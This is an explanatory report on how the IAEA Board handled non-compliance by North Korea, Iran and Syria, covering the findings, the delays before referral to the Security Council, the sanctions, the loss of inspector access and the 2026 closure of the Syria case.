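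No inspectors have returned. The Agency now relies on satellite images and published material, some of it North Korea's own. In a report dated 28 August 2026, it identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un with satellite images of the building under construction. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* gives the Agency's estimate that the plant could hold up to 28 cascades, the linked sets of centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Agency also reported signs that a new annex at another enrichment site, Kangson, had begun operating in January.

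On 18 November 2026, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that North Korea had been extending the original Yongbyon enrichment plant since mid-September and that the extension was "externally complete" by late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). He could describe only the outside of the extension. The Agency has never sampled the two waste sites, and it still cannot say how much plutonium North Korea had separated by 1992.

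## How did Iran's case reach the Security Council in 2006?

In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, said publicly that Iran had built nuclear facilities without declaring them to the IAEA. The most important were at Natanz and Arak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), the United States already knew about at least some of this work. Inspectors visited in February 2003, and Iran acknowledged that it was building two plants at Natanz to enrich uranium with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the uranium-235. Iran also planned a heavy-water reactor at Arak, and its used fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons.

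Building these plants without telling the Agency was probably not a breach in itself. Under the version of Code 3.1 that then applied to Iran, it did not have to provide design information until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran's undeclared use of uranium was a much clearer breach. It had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 but did not report them until 2003, and 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas from that shipment were missing. Iranian officials first blamed leaking valves, but in October 2003 they admitted that they had used the gas to test centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran. Inspectors had already found particles of enriched uranium there that did not match anything Iran had declared.

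On 12 September the Board had called it "essential and urgent" for Iran to correct its failures and cooperate fully by the end of October. On 21 October Iran admitted in a letter to the Agency to the centrifuge tests, a laser enrichment programme and the separation of a little plutonium between 1988 and 1992. Iran asked the Agency to take into account that it had feared full disclosure would bring more sanctions.

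The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), which Director General ElBaradei issued on 10 November, reported that Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12. Iran had followed a "policy of concealment" until the previous month, which had led to breaches of its safeguards agreement. Most of the breaches involved small quantities of material, but they concerned enrichment and plutonium separation, the steps that matter most for making a bomb. ElBaradei wrote that there was so far no evidence linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme.

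### Why the Board held back

On the day of Iran's letter, the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany were in Tehran, where Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and apply an Additional Protocol. The three governments wanted to preserve that agreement. The United States wanted the Board to find Iran in non-compliance, or at least to threaten Security Council action. Britain, France and Germany replied that Iran might stop cooperating if the Board pressed too hard, according to NTI's *Iran and the IAEA*, and the rest of the Board also opposed the threat.

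The Board's resolution of 26 November therefore "strongly deplores" Iran's breaches without calling them non-compliance. It also warns that if any further serious failures came to light, the Board would meet immediately to consider "all options at its disposal". The resolution has the same title as ElBaradei's report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

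The United States did not push for a finding in March 2004. It tried again that September but could not persuade the Board, the Arms Control Association reported. In November 2004 Iran and the three European governments agreed on a more detailed suspension, which also covered making and testing centrifuge parts. At Iran's insistence, the Board's resolution welcoming the deal called the suspension a "voluntary, non-legally binding, confidence-building measure", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Says Iran Deal Is Not Reassuring*.

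The head of the American delegation reminded the Board that any UN member may take a threat to peace to the Security Council. The United States could have done so without waiting for the Board. It probably waited because at least two Council members would have vetoed action on a complaint from the United States alone, and a Board decision would show that other governments agreed.

The Europeans had good reasons for their approach. Iran had a legal right to enrich uranium under safeguards, so the Board could not order it to stop, and holding back a report to the Council was one of the few things the Europeans could offer in exchange for a suspension. But this tied the Board's judgement of past breaches to a negotiation about future enrichment. As long as Iran kept its centrifuges idle, the Board did not report the breaches to the Council under Article XII.C.

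### The finding of September 2005

In August 2005, under its newly elected president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran restarted its conversion plant at Isfahan, which turns processed uranium ore into the gas used in centrifuges. The talks broke down, and the Europeans joined the American campaign to report Iran to the Security Council.

They first tried to persuade the Board to report Iran immediately. This proved too controversial, and after several days of negotiation, described in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*, the Board found Iran in non-compliance but put off the report. In its resolution of 24 September, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), the Board found that Iran's breaches "constitute non compliance in the context of Article XII.C" and that its concealment had raised questions within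 the Security Council's competence, the test in Article III.B.4. The resolution states that the Board "will address the timing and content" of the report and the notification, but gives no date.

The finding was based on breaches that ElBaradei had reported more than 22 months earlier. In the same resolution, the Board noted that Iran had made good progress in correcting them. The agency still had unanswered questions, but the main change since 2003 was that Iran had resumed work it had suspended voluntarily. Critics can fairly say that the Board punished Iran for doing something legal, but the finding was still sound in law, because correcting a breach does not undo it, and Article XII.C covers any non-compliance that the Board finds "to have occurred".

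An Iranian broadcaster asked ElBaradei that day whether he had ever reported non-compliance. He answered that he had reported breaches and that it was for the Board to judge whether they amounted to non-compliance, according to the IAEA's *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statement on Iran* (2005). He said whether to report Iran to the Council was "a policy judgement" for the Board. The Europeans had wanted a progress report from ElBaradei by November but dropped the deadline because they feared losing votes. An American official admitted that how the Board would eventually trigger its report to the Council was an "open legal question".

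Russia and China abstained. The Russian foreign ministry said Russia did so because the text contained "ambiguous assessments" and the IAEA could still settle the matter itself (Iran Watch, *Press Release Regarding Adoption by IAEA Board of Governors of Resolution*, 2005).

### The report of February 2006

Russia used the delay to promote a compromise. Iran would own part of a plant in Russia that would enrich Iranian uranium, so it would not need a large enrichment plant of its own. Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* says the United States and the Europeans backed the idea, partly to win Russian and Chinese votes for reporting Iran to the Security Council if the compromise failed.

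On 3 January 2006 Iran announced that it would resume centrifuge research. A week later it broke the Agency's seals at Natanz and two other sites while inspectors watched. The three European governments said the talks had reached an impasse and called for a special Board meeting. At the end of January they met the United States, Russia and China in London. All six agreed that the Board should report Iran, but Russia and China got the others to agree that the Council would not act before the Board's next regular meeting in March.

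The Board voted on 4 February, 133 days after the finding.

| | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Finding of non-compliance; report postponed | Report to the Security Council |
| In favour | 22 | 27 |
| Against | 1 (Venezuela) | 3 (Cuba, Syria, Venezuela) |
| Abstaining | 12, including Russia, China, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa | 5 |
| Russia and China | Abstained | In favour |

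The vote totals are not directly comparable, because part of the 35-member Board changes every autumn, and Cuba and Syria had only just joined. But Russia and China did change their votes. They had gained a pause, and Russia's offer was still open. Iran had also made Russia and China's case for patience harder to defend by breaking the seals.

Russia's and China's votes mattered more than the size of the majority, because either country could have vetoed any action by the Council. When the Board found North Korea in non-compliance in 1993, it reported the case the same day, over China's opposition, and the Council responded with a resolution that imposed no penalty. With Iran, the Board waited before reporting the case, and the Council imposed sanctions within eleven months of the report. The delay seems to have helped the Council agree on sanctions, but two cases don't prove that waiting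 works, and Iran restarted its centrifuge programme while the Board waited.

The UN secretary-general passed ElBaradei's covering letter to the Council, and it was published as Annan (2006), *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General*. The covering letter does not contain the word "non-compliance", and it gives the steps required of Iran only by referring to a paragraph of the Board's February resolution. That resolution is enclosed, along with the Agency's earlier reports and resolutions, including the resolution that contains the non-compliance finding.

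An inspectors' brief dated 31 January, one of the enclosures, shows that Iran was still admitting inspectors under its safeguards agreement and acting as if its Additional Protocol were in force, so this was not mainly a case of refused access. In November Iran had let inspectors take samples at Parchin, a military site. But it had declined to make one scientist available for interview and had refused to hand over a copy of a 15-page document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in nuclear weapons. It did let inspectors read the document and seal it.

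### What the Council asked for

An American official had told Kerr that Washington hoped for a statement from the Council's president, then a resolution making the Board's demands binding, then travel bans and asset freezes by mid- to late summer, with tougher measures later if needed. The Council followed roughly that order but took longer.

On 29 March 2006 the Security Council's president issued a non-binding statement calling on Iran to take the steps the IAEA Board had listed. In July the Council adopted Resolution 1696, a provisional measure under Article 40 of the UN Charter, which made the suspension of enrichment mandatory but imposed no sanctions. In December the Council unanimously imposed the first sanctions in Resolution 1737, which banned trade that could help Iran's enrichment, heavy-water and missile work and froze the assets of people and companies involved.

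Resolutions 1747 (March 2007) and 1803 (March 2008) added further restrictions, while Resolution 1835 (September 2008) only repeated the existing demands. Resolution 1929 (June 2010) was the harshest and banned the sale of most heavy weapons to Iran. By then the Council was no longer united, and Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated a fuel exchange with Iran, voted against it.

Only some of the Council's demands concerned inspectors, and few of them restated what Iran already owed the Agency.

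| What the Council asked of Iran | Subject | Did the safeguards agreement already require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation with the IAEA's investigation | Access | In part |
| Interviews, purchasing records and visits to military workshops | Access | No |
| Ratification of the Additional Protocol | Access | No |
| Return to modified Code 3.1 (from 2010) | Access to design information | Yes, in the Agency's view |
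| Suspension of enrichment and reprocessing | Enrichment and plutonium | No |
| Suspension of heavy-water projects | Plutonium | No |
| No work on missiles able to carry nuclear weapons (from 2010) | Missiles | No |

Inspectors needed the wider access because, as ElBaradei had told the Board, the Agency's authority to investigate weapons work was limited unless there was some connection to nuclear material. If they wanted to see a firm's purchasing records or question a professor about a vacuum pump, they often had no right to insist. The September 2005 resolution describes the wider access as going beyond both the safeguards agreement and the protocol.

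Iran objected most to the demand for suspension. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. After the 2005 finding, Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed in a statement that this right covered every stage of making nuclear fuel. The Council acknowledged the treaty right in Resolution 1803 but kept its demand. It could legally do so because, under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the duty to carry out the Council's decisions prevails over any other treaty.

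The demand still created two difficulties. Iran could no longer end the case by correcting its breaches, most of which it had already corrected, because the sanctions now also depended on a separate dispute over enrichment. The second difficulty was that Iran had offered a concession on the written understanding that it was voluntary, and the Council had turned it into a legal duty. That may make other governments less willing to offer inspectors voluntary concessions. Findlay considers the IAEA's reporting on the suspension pointless because Iran had made clear from the start that it would never accept one.

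The governments behind the resolutions reasonably answered that a country that had hidden an enrichment programme for 18 years could learn to make bomb material in a plant that inspectors visited every month, then expel the inspectors. Better access would have given warning of that but not prevented it.

### What the inspectors lost

Two days before the vote, Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, wrote that Iran would suspend all voluntary cooperation if its case was reported to the Security Council. On 6 February the Agency received a letter saying that Iran had done so. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and asked the Agency to remove every camera and seal that the safeguards agreement did not require. Inspectors removed them on 12 February. By then Iran had begun feeding uranium gas into a single centrifuge, and by 15 February it was feeding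 ten.

Iran was within its rights, because its parliament had never ratified the protocol it signed in 2003. Routine inspections continued, so the Agency could still account for the uranium at Natanz. But it lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges and the right to visit undeclared places at short notice, which had been its best means of detecting a second, hidden plant.

In March 2007, the month of Resolution 1747, Iran also renounced modified Code 3.1, which the Agency regarded as binding. Iran used the decision to justify withholding updated designs for the Arak reactor and to keep inspectors from checking the site until August 2009. In September 2009, Iran told the Agency about Fordow, an enrichment plant under construction near the city of Qom. It argued that under the old version of the code it did not have to report the plant sooner.

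The Board responded mildly. In November 2009 it called Iran's silence about the Fordow plant "inconsistent with" the Subsidiary Arrangements, and in September 2012 it expressed "serious concern" about Iran's disregard of earlier resolutions. It made no new finding of non-compliance and sent no new report under Article XII.C. The Board may have seen little to gain from another report once the Security Council had the case, but as a result it imposed no separate penalty on Iran for hiding Fordow until 2009.

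The investigation of Iran's past nuclear work also stalled. Under a plan agreed in August 2007, Iran answered most of the Agency's old questions. The remaining ones concerned possible weapons work, including tests with high explosives and the design of a missile warhead. Iran questioned the authenticity of some evidence and said answering would expose secrets about its conventional weapons. The Agency proposed ways to protect those secrets, but Iran did not provide the information. Between January 2012 and May 2013, the two sides met ten times to negotiate an approach, then abandoned it for a new one.

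### Did the sanctions produce the 2015 deal?

In November 2013 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit parts of its programme while they negotiated. On 14 July 2015 the seven governments concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment, made the core of the Arak reactor unusable and resumed applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and the other governments lifted sanctions in return. When the limits took effect on 16 January 2016, the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran ended.

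Supporters of sanctions can point to the terms of that exchange. Iran ignored most of the Council's demands for seven years, then gave up a large part of its programme in return for the removal of sanctions, so it evidently wanted them gone. The timing also fits, since the deepest cuts to Iran's oil income came in 2012, shortly before serious bargaining began.

However, the United States and the European Union imposed those oil and banking sanctions themselves. The Council's resolutions helped by giving other countries and banks a legal reason to cooperate, but the IAEA's report deserves only part of the credit for the pressure. In 2013, Iranians also elected Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator who had promised to end the country's isolation, and the United States accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. The deal therefore dropped the Council's central demand. The programme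 had also grown despite sanctions, from a handful of installed centrifuges when the Board reported Iran to the Council to about 19,000 by 2013.

The evidence for the opposing claim, that the Agency lost access because of the report, is simpler. Iran had said it would end its voluntary cooperation if the Board reported it, and it did so within two days. It is harder to know how long that cooperation would have lasted without the report. Iran had already restarted conversion and broken the seals on its centrifuges before the vote, and it was using the inspectors' extra access as leverage. If the Board had never reported Iran for fear of losing that access, it would have let Iran set the terms.

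Both claims seem largely right, and they describe the same bargain at different dates. The Agency lost its wider access in February 2006 and regained it almost ten years later, as one of Iran's concessions in exchange for sanctions relief. Sanctions were probably necessary, since Iran would otherwise have had much less reason to negotiate, but they were not sufficient until the other governments compromised on enrichment. In the meantime, the Agency lost years when it could have monitored the centrifuge workshops and looked for sites like Fordow.

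The Agency never recovered some of the information it had missed. In December 2015 it issued its final assessment of the suspected weapons work. It had found no sign of such work after 2009, but it could not carry out the checks it needed at Parchin, and it judged some of Iran's explanations implausible. The Board closed its consideration of these questions on 15 December without declaring them all resolved. With access restored, the Agency reported in 2018 and 2019 that it had visited every location in Iran that it needed to see. But Iran had still not ratified the Additional Protocol, so it could again stop applying the Protocol without breaking its safeguards agreement.

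## What happened when Syria refused access to its sites?

Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. Within seven weeks, Syrian crews had taken away much of the equipment, demolished what was left of the building and levelled the ground. The IAEA received an explanation only on 24 April 2008, when the United States told its Secretariat that the building had been an undeclared nuclear reactor. The Agency also received information that North Korea had helped build the reactor and that three other sites in Syria were connected with it.

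Syria let inspectors visit Dair Alzour once, in June 2008, and told them the building had been a military one connected with missiles. The inspectors' samples contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of chemically processed natural uranium, which Syria said came from the Israeli missiles. After that visit, Syria did not let them return to the site or see the three other sites, the debris or the building's technical documents. It argued that all four sites were military and non-nuclear, so its safeguards agreement did not require it to provide more. The Agency replied that comprehensive safeguards agreements contain no exception for military sites, and offered arrangements to protect Syria's secrets.

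Syria cooperated elsewhere. At a small research reactor in Damascus, inspectors had found uranium particles that did not match Syria's accounts. Syria eventually admitted to unreported experiments there, and in April 2011 it let inspectors take samples at a plant in Homs to check the new explanation. The results were consistent with that explanation, and the Agency went back to treating the reactor as routine.

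### Judging a building that no longer existed

In May 2011 Yukiya Amano, then Director General, told the Board that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) explains how his staff reached that judgement after almost three years without access.

The IAEA began by comparing the bombed building with known reactors. Commercial satellite pictures from before the bombing showed that its dimensions were close to those of North Korea's experimental reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts could make out a central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pool for used fuel in pictures that two governments supplied from just after the bombing. Because those governments may well have wanted a particular answer, the Agency had some reason to obtain its own radar image, which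 agreed with their pictures as far as its resolution allowed.

The staff also checked Syria's explanations against the physical evidence.

| Syria's explanation | What the Agency checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The uranium came from Israeli missiles | The shape and distribution of the particles | Low probability |
| The pumps supplied a civilian water plant about 5 km away | The pipes before and after the bombing | Syria connected the pumps to the plant only after the bombing |
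| The area had too little electricity for a reactor | Buried power equipment, and pumps that inspectors saw running | Supply possibly sufficient |
| The building was for missiles | Its layout, materials, openings and water supply | Unlikely |
| Barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding, was for hospital treatment rooms | The shipping papers | They gave the use as acid filtration |

None of this evidence was conclusive. The graphite particles were too small to test for the purity a reactor needs, the steel also had non-nuclear uses, and the Agency could not determine where the uranium came from. The evidence was persuasive in combination. A missile store does not need enough river water to remove 25 megawatts of heat, and few other buildings would have that water supply, uranium dust and the internal layout of a reactor.

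In a footnote, the Secretariat wrote that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible and that the Agency must draw "reasonable" inferences from all available information. "Very likely" is also well above the balance of probabilities, the standard Carlson applies to findings of diversion.

The Secretariat does not seem to have simply held Syria's refusals against it. Syria had also refused access to the three other places, and the Secretariat declined to assess those because it had too little information. The refusals mattered indirectly, because Syria offered no documents to support its account of Dair Alzour, so that account did little to weaken the evidence from the pictures and samples.

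### Why the Agency never asked for a special inspection

The template safeguards agreement allows a special inspection when a state's information is inadequate, and the Agency had described Syria's information as inadequate. Neither Mohamed ElBaradei nor Amano formally requested a special inspection, and the May 2011 report does not discuss the option.

In a 2010 cable published by WikiLeaks, American diplomats wrote that the Secretariat might eventually request a special inspection but that there was "no guarantee" of it. They thought a Board resolution pressing Syria to cooperate was "probably long overdue". They were also interested in the legal argument that such a request would be urgent and essential, and therefore compulsory.

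That argument would have been hard to make, because the Board would have had to explain why it was urgent to see a site where the building was gone and the debris buried. If the Board had declined to back the request, other governments would have learned that they could refuse one too. Even a successful request might have backfired, because Syria could have shown inspectors empty rooms and claimed the inspection had cleared it. North Korea's reaction to the 1993 request was another reason for caution.

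There were also reasons to request a special inspection. The three related sites were still standing, and any evidence there could only deteriorate. A formal request would have forced Syria to defend its claim that military sites were exempt. If Syria had then defied a demand from the Board, that breach would have been much easier to prove than the existence of a demolished reactor. By not asking, the Agency also added to the impression that a special inspection is an accusation reserved for extreme cases.

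The case for requesting a special inspection seems stronger, at least in 2008 or 2009. Inspectors finally took samples at the three sites in 2024 and found uranium particles at one of them, so there was probably something to find. But the largest discovery came later, at a different site, and a special inspection limited to those three would have missed it.

Amano's approach had the advantage of requiring nothing from Syria. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he said Syria had been given "ample time" to cooperate and that the Agency had enough information to reach a conclusion anyway.

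### The finding of June 2011

Thirteen countries, including the United States, sponsored a draft resolution, which the Board adopted on 9 June 2011, 16 days after Amano's report. Unlike with Iran, the Board made the finding and the report to the Security Council in the same resolution. Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims* gives the vote as 17 in favour and six against, with 11 abstentions and Mongolia absent. Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela voted against. The resolution passed even though fewer than half of the 35 governors supported it.

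In its 2011 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, the IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance for building an undeclared reactor and not providing its design information. Syria had also kept inspectors out for three years, but the Board mentioned these refusals only in the preamble, as a matter of "serious concern". It did not make a separate finding that the Agency was unable to verify Syria's nuclear material.

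This is also the closest the Board has come to treating a breach of Code 3.1, the rule on design information, as enough for a finding. The precedent is imperfect because the Board also cited two articles of the safeguards agreement itself, and few cases will involve an undeclared reactor.

*The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that supporters said the Board had to defend the credibility of safeguards after nearly four years of Syrian defiance. Diplomats from countries that abstained told the Arms Control Association that the case was not strong enough, and pointed to the words "very likely". The association's article, *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, also quotes a statement objecting that the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat to international peace and security".

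Past breaches count, so the site's destruction was not a good argument against making a finding. The Board had reported Romania over an experiment that was seven years old. If destroying a facility ended the matter, a state caught with one would have a strong reason to demolish it. The destruction is a better argument against sanctions, because it is hard to call a levelled site a threat to the peace.

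However, the objection wrongly assumed that there was nothing beyond the reactor. Syria still had tons of undeclared natural uranium reactor fuel, but nobody outside the country could check this in 2011 because Syria was refusing access to the related sites. The fuel was not an immediate danger, since natural uranium cannot be made into a bomb without a reactor or an enrichment plant, but the Council might have viewed the case differently had it known.

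The UN secretary-general sent the Board's resolution and Amano's report to the Council on 16 June (United Nations, *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General*, 2011). The Council discussed the case but adopted nothing. The vote in Vienna had made this predictable, because Russia and China had opposed the finding and either could veto a resolution. Three of the countries that had abstained, Brazil, India and South Africa, also had seats on the Council that year. The Board made its finding and referred Syria to the Council at the same time, so it gave up the chance to win Russia and China over between the two steps, as it had won them over on Iran. It is doubtful, though, that a few more months would have changed their minds about Syria.

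### Thirteen years without an answer

In February 2012, as Syria was sliding into civil war, it cited the security situation and told the Agency that it would reply in detail later. An IAEA chronology shows that directors general then raised Syria at one Board meeting after another. The Agency was still waiting for the reply in August 2023, when Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, wrote to Syria's foreign minister offering to start again. Grossi described those years to reporters as "talking past each other", according to The National (2024).

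Assad then allowed some access. Grossi met him in Damascus in March 2024, and they agreed on a process to clear up the remaining questions. That June, Syria let inspectors take samples at two of the three related places, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024). The IAEA reported in 2025 that inspectors had visited the third in October 2024, two months before rebels overthrew Assad.

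The samples from one place contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards making fuel. Syria's new government said it had no information that could explain the particles. In June 2025 President Ahmed al-Sharaa promised full cooperation, and inspectors returned to the place the next day to take more samples.

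Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Syria wrote to the Agency on 17 July 2026, disclosing a hidden store of nuclear material and inviting inspectors to see it. Inspectors went in August and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods. Grossi said they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it, AP reported. The Agency now has cameras there, and Syria says the material will stay in the country. Inspectors also returned to Dair Alzour, where Syrian and IAEA experts have been digging the reactor's remains out from under reinforced concrete.

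Grossi reported on 1 September that the Agency had resolved its questions, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). He listed three facilities that Assad's government should have declared: the reactor, a plant that made its fuel and the store. The new government had remedied this by supplying the missing design information and accounts of the nuclear material.

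The discoveries offer a rare chance to check a judgement that the Agency had reached without access. The Agency was right about the reactor, whose size, shape and water pipes had been visible from above. It had not been able to identify the fuel plant or the store. Satellite pictures are much less useful for finding metal rods behind a wall, and the original allegation, that the reactor did not yet contain nuclear material, gave inspectors no information about where the fuel was.

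The reactor's purpose is still disputed. Grossi said that it could have produced material for nuclear weapons. Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, told AFP there was "no evidence of any weapons programme" and suggested that Syria may have meant to make plutonium for North Korea (Zappei, 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*).

### How the Board closed the case

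On 9 September 2026 the Board adopted a resolution by consensus stating that Syria was no longer in non-compliance and that the 2011 finding was "terminated". *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia submitted the resolution. Article XII.C contains no procedure for ending a finding, so the Board used an ordinary resolution.

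The Board encouraged Syria to continue the excavation and asked Grossi for updates as appropriate. Britain supported closing the case but wants to know where the uranium came from, according to its representative, Farrey (2026), in *Syria*. The Board's decision not to wait for that answer seems reasonable, because Syria had corrected the breaches in the 2011 finding and the supplier's identity is largely a question about another country's conduct. A more practical weakness is that Syria still has no Additional Protocol, so short-notice visits to undeclared places depend largely on its goodwill. The EU (2026) urged it to bring one into force without delay.

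### Did the open finding achieve anything?

Assad did not open his sites when the IAEA Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, and he ignored the report for more than a decade. He faced few consequences, since the Council imposed no penalties and the Board's resolution did not cut assistance to Syria. When he agreed to talks in 2024, the IAEA announced more help with cancer care at the same time. Syria's case therefore does not prove that reporting a state produces access.

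But the finding kept the question open. Without it, the governors might have dropped a case about a demolished building in a country at war, and a new government would have had less reason to revive it. The 2011 resolution gave that government a fairly clear list of what it had to provide and something to gain by providing it. Syria's foreign ministry called the closure "an important diplomatic and legal achievement" that would help Syria work with other countries on peaceful nuclear technology.

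The change of government explains more. Assad had let inspectors into the three places they already knew about, but not back to Dair Alzour, and he had not disclosed the fuel. His successors had no reason to protect his secrets, much like Romania's new government in 1992. They may also have been under military pressure. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an Axios report that Israel had threatened to bomb "Site 99", where Israeli officials said Assad's government had stored nuclear material. Such a threat would have given the new government a good reason to invite inspectors, with or without a finding against Syria.

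## What did the finding and report against Iran in 2025 and 2026 change?

The United States left the 2015 deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. From 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol for the second time, and in April it began enriching uranium to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons. Other governments were alarmed, but none of these steps in itself broke Iran's safeguards agreement.

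The Board's case was about much older work. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. They later found more at other undeclared sites.

According to the preamble of the IAEA resolution of 12 June 2025, the Agency concluded that Turquzabad and two other places, Lavisan-Shian and Varamin, had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The Agency also concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from that programme at Turquzabad until 2018, then moved it elsewhere, and that some uranium from undeclared metal-making experiments in the late 1990s was unaccounted for.

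Iran maintained that it had declared everything it should. Between 2020 and 2024 the Board passed five resolutions asking for better answers. The traces came from a programme that had ended two decades earlier, but they still mattered because in 2025 the Agency still did not know where the leftover material was.

### 454 days from finding to report

On 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over this undeclared material were non-compliance. It put off the report to the Security Council in almost the same words as in September 2005. The delay was 454 days, compared with 133 days after the 2005 decision.

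| Board meeting | For, against, abstaining | What the Board did | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Found non-compliance; put off the report | Iran and the United States were negotiating |
| September 2025 | No vote on a report | Put it off again | Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | Demanded access and an account of the uranium; made no report | UN sanctions had returned in September |
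| March 2026 | No vote on a report | Put it off again | A new war had begun two days earlier |
| June 2026 | 21, 3, 10 | Recalled the finding; repeated the demands; made no report | Iran and the United States were negotiating again |
| September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Inspectors had seen no nuclear facility since June |

In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, the four governments that sponsored the September 2026 resolution describe every postponement as extra time for Iran to change course. This explanation is believable for 2025, when there were talks or an inspection agreement to protect. It is a strange one for March 2026, when the United States, one of the four, was bombing Iran and no governor can have expected Iran to welcome inspectors. In June 2026 the motive was diplomatic again. Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium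 stocks* (2026) noted that even a resolution without a report could complicate Washington's talks with Tehran.

In November 2025, the IAEA Board passed a resolution telling Director General Rafael Grossi to report on Iran's uranium and centrifuges before every quarterly meeting, and to send the same reports to the Security Council. The Council had therefore been receiving Grossi's reports for months before it received the Board's formal report on Iran.

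The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2025, but some accounts misdate the finding. The Arms Control Association, for example, writes that the Board made the finding in June 2026 because Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. However, the second paragraph of the IAEA's June 2026 resolution begins with "Recalls" and repeats the 2025 finding. In the next paragraph, the Board regrets Iran's failure to remedy its non-compliance, "including" its failure to give access to material it had previously declared. The Board has thus treated the refusals since the bombing as part of an uncorrected breach and has never made a separate finding about them.

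The Board made its non-compliance finding before the attacks on Iran began, which undermines Iran's main defence. After the September 2026 vote, its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said Iran "has not been in non-compliance" and that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). That could answer a finding made in 2026, but not the Board's earlier one.

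### Did the finding prepare the way for the strikes?

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the finding. Alvira says Israel reportedly chose the date because of the finding, and this link is central to Iran's complaint. Iranian media go further. ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* accuses Grossi of feeding Western pressure on Iran with biased reports.

There is some truth in this. In the resolution, the Board said that Grossi's inability to vouch for the peaceful nature of Iran's programme raised questions for the Security Council. That statement was very useful to a government about to attack, because it came from a source that looked neutral. The Board also endorsed the talks between Iran and the United States in the same resolution. Ten days after the resolution, the United States, which had supported it, also bombed Iran.

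But an air campaign on that scale takes far more than a day to prepare, so the vote can't have caused Israel to plan one. The finding also gave Israel no legal permission to attack. The Board cannot authorise force, and it had not yet reported the case to the UN Security Council, which can. The Board also did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Grossi said in October 2025 that Iran was not building one and had not been, and complained that people often misquoted the Agency, according to Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons* (2025).

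The finding probably influenced the date of Israel's attack and made the attack easier to defend in public, but Israel would probably have attacked without it. This does not make the finding wrong. If the Board kept quiet about breaches whenever someone might use its words to justify an attack, the states with the most dangerous enemies could break their agreements freely. But other governments saw that the attack followed the finding, and the next one to face a finding may fear being bombed more than it fears action by the Security Council.

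### What inspectors could still see

Grossi withdrew all his inspectors by the end of June 2025 because of the fighting. By then, Israel and the United States had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three working enrichment plants. In early July, an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the Agency and required the Supreme National Security Council's approval for any future inspection.

That September, Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran's security council approved it but warned that it would end if anyone took new hostile measures against Iran, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran had already called the deal void before the Board met in November, and that Araghchi formally ended it after the vote, blaming the Board's resolution. But the Agency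 had reported a week earlier that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, so the resolution probably did little to reduce inspectors' access.

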